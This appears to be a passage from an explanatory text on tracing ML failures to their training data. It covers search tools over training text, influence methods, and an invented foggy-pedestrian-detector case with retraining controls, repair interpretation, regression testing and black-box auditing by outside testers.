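A language model's training text can run to trillions of tokens, so nobody can read through it for suspicious passages. In 2025, the Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace, a search tool for its OLMo models, whose training text is public. In seconds, the tool finds long word sequences in a model's answer that also appear verbatim in the training text, keeps the more distinctive ones, and shows the documents that contain them.

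A tool that searches the training text can help confirm memorisation. Suppose a model still answers 12 after a tester changes the number of pens in a published problem. If the training text contains the original problem with the answer 12, memorisation becomes a much more likely explanation. Finding no match is weaker evidence against memorisation, since the model could have learned the answer from a translation or a paraphrase. A match also doesn't prove that the document caused the output, because common phrases appear in many places.

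Infini-gram mini, a 2025 follow-up project, compresses the search index so that much larger collections of web text can be searched. Its developers used it to run the duplicate check described above on a far larger scale, looking for benchmark questions in web text.

The training passages that state a fact can differ from those that influence a model's answers about it. Chang and colleagues at Google showed this in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), using a model with 8 billion parameters and more than 160 billion tokens of training text. Their gradient-based method was best at finding passages that influenced the model's answers, but an ordinary keyword search was better at finding passages that contained the fact. Keyword search is therefore the better tool for checking whether a benchmark question leaked into the training data, while explaining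 a wrong answer also requires influence estimates.

### Confirming the cause by retraining

The 12 foggy frames are still only a suspected cause. To test this, the developer trains the detector on five versions of the data, with five random seeds (starting values) for each, and measures the miss rate in light fog on streets absent from the training data. These results are also invented.

| Training data | Average miss rate in light fog | Range over five runs |
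|---|---|---|
| Original | 31% | 28–34% |
| Labels of the 12 frames corrected | 15% | 12–18% |
| The 12 frames removed | 18% | 15–21% |
| 12 random images removed | 31% | 28–35% |
| 12 correctly labelled foggy images removed | 35% | 31–39% |

Removing 12 random images changes nothing, so the improvement doesn't come from retraining on slightly less data. But 12 images drawn at random from 100,000 will almost never include fog. The last row is a stricter control because it removes as many foggy images as the second repair. Removing them makes the detector worse, so the problem is the particular frames that the second repair removes.

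Several seeds are necessary because retrained copies of a model can differ widely. D'Amour and colleagues' copies had a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points on pixelated images. With that much variation, the difference between two averages of five runs has a margin of error of about 3.5 points. The 16-point gain from correcting the labels is far larger than this margin, but the 3-point advantage of correcting the frames over removing them is within it, so the developer can't yet say which of those two repairs is better.

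After the labels are corrected, the detector still misses 15% of people in fog. The limit is 13%, which is 5 points above the 8% it misses in clear air. The developer adds 500 foggy images from many different streets, and the miss rate in fog falls to 10%. The wrong labels caused most of the failure, and a lack of foggy scenes seems to explain much of the rest.

The order of the repairs affects what the developer learns. If the developer had added the new images first, the share of foggy images with the wrong label would have fallen from 30% to about 2%. The miss rate would probably have fallen too, and the developer might have attributed the whole drop to better coverage. Other repairs can be misread in similar ways.

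| Repair that works | What it suggests | What else to check |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting labels | The model had learned from the wrong labels | Whether removing the examples works as well; if not, the corrected examples also supply missing coverage |
| More varied data | A condition was missing, or a shortcut has stopped predicting the label | Whether the new data merely diluted wrong labels |
| Stronger regularisation | The model fitted its training data too closely | Whether the output has become too flat where it ought to change |
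| Earlier stopping | The model learned the fault late in training, as it often does with wrong labels | Whether the model now misses rare cases that it used to get right |

Two of these repairs can fix the same fault. A developer could fix the failure in fog by stopping training earlier and never discover that the labels were wrong. Stopping earlier also risks leaving the model without enough training to learn rare, correct examples, such as the few images of people in wheelchairs. If no repair works, the remaining causes in the previous section's table are worth checking, especially fragile features and differences between the development software and the deployed software.

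The developer should test a repaired detector under conditions that played no part in the repair. If the developer added simulated fog to the training images and tested with the same simulation, a good score might only mean that the detector had learned to handle that simulation. Better tests would use real fog, other densities, another camera, and perhaps drizzle or smoke. The developer should also rerun the earlier tests, because a detector that handles fog better but misses more people at night may be no safer overall. Adel and colleagues call this regression testing, which checks that a change has not damaged something that used to work.

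### When the training data are secret

An outside tester often has access only to the finished system. She can still reproduce the failure, find its trigger and change one feature at a time. In the invented case, she would discover that the detector fails at a visibility of 450 metres and recovers at 300, which is good evidence of a local fault. But she couldn't tell whether wrong labels, a shortcut or too few foggy images had caused it.

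Feldman and Zhang point to research showing that a network's outputs can reveal whether a particular example was in its training set, often because its confidence is unusually high on examples from that set. This works best when the model has memorised a lot, and is probably less reliable for a large language model that was trained on most of its text only once. With language models, a tester can also try versions of published problems that have new answers, or search public web text for the test questions. Finding the questions there shows only that the developer could have trained on them.

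If the provider lets customers train the model further, the tester can train it on a few hundred correctly labelled foggy images and measure the effect on new streets. An improvement would suggest that the fault lies in what the model learned rather than, for instance, in the camera. It would not show whether the original labels were wrong or missing, because the new images would help in either case.

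Testers usually learn most by asking the developer specific questions about the data, as the US road safety regulator did with Tesla. AI Verify expects companies that use another firm's model to show that they tried to find out what data went into it and when it performs poorly. A developer who won't share any training images may still agree to search them. The tester could send ten images the model gets wrong and ask how many near neighbours each has in the training data, how many separate recordings those neighbours come from, and whether two people who check the labels independently agree with them. The answers would not reveal any training images, and in this case they would lead the tester to the woman at the kerb.
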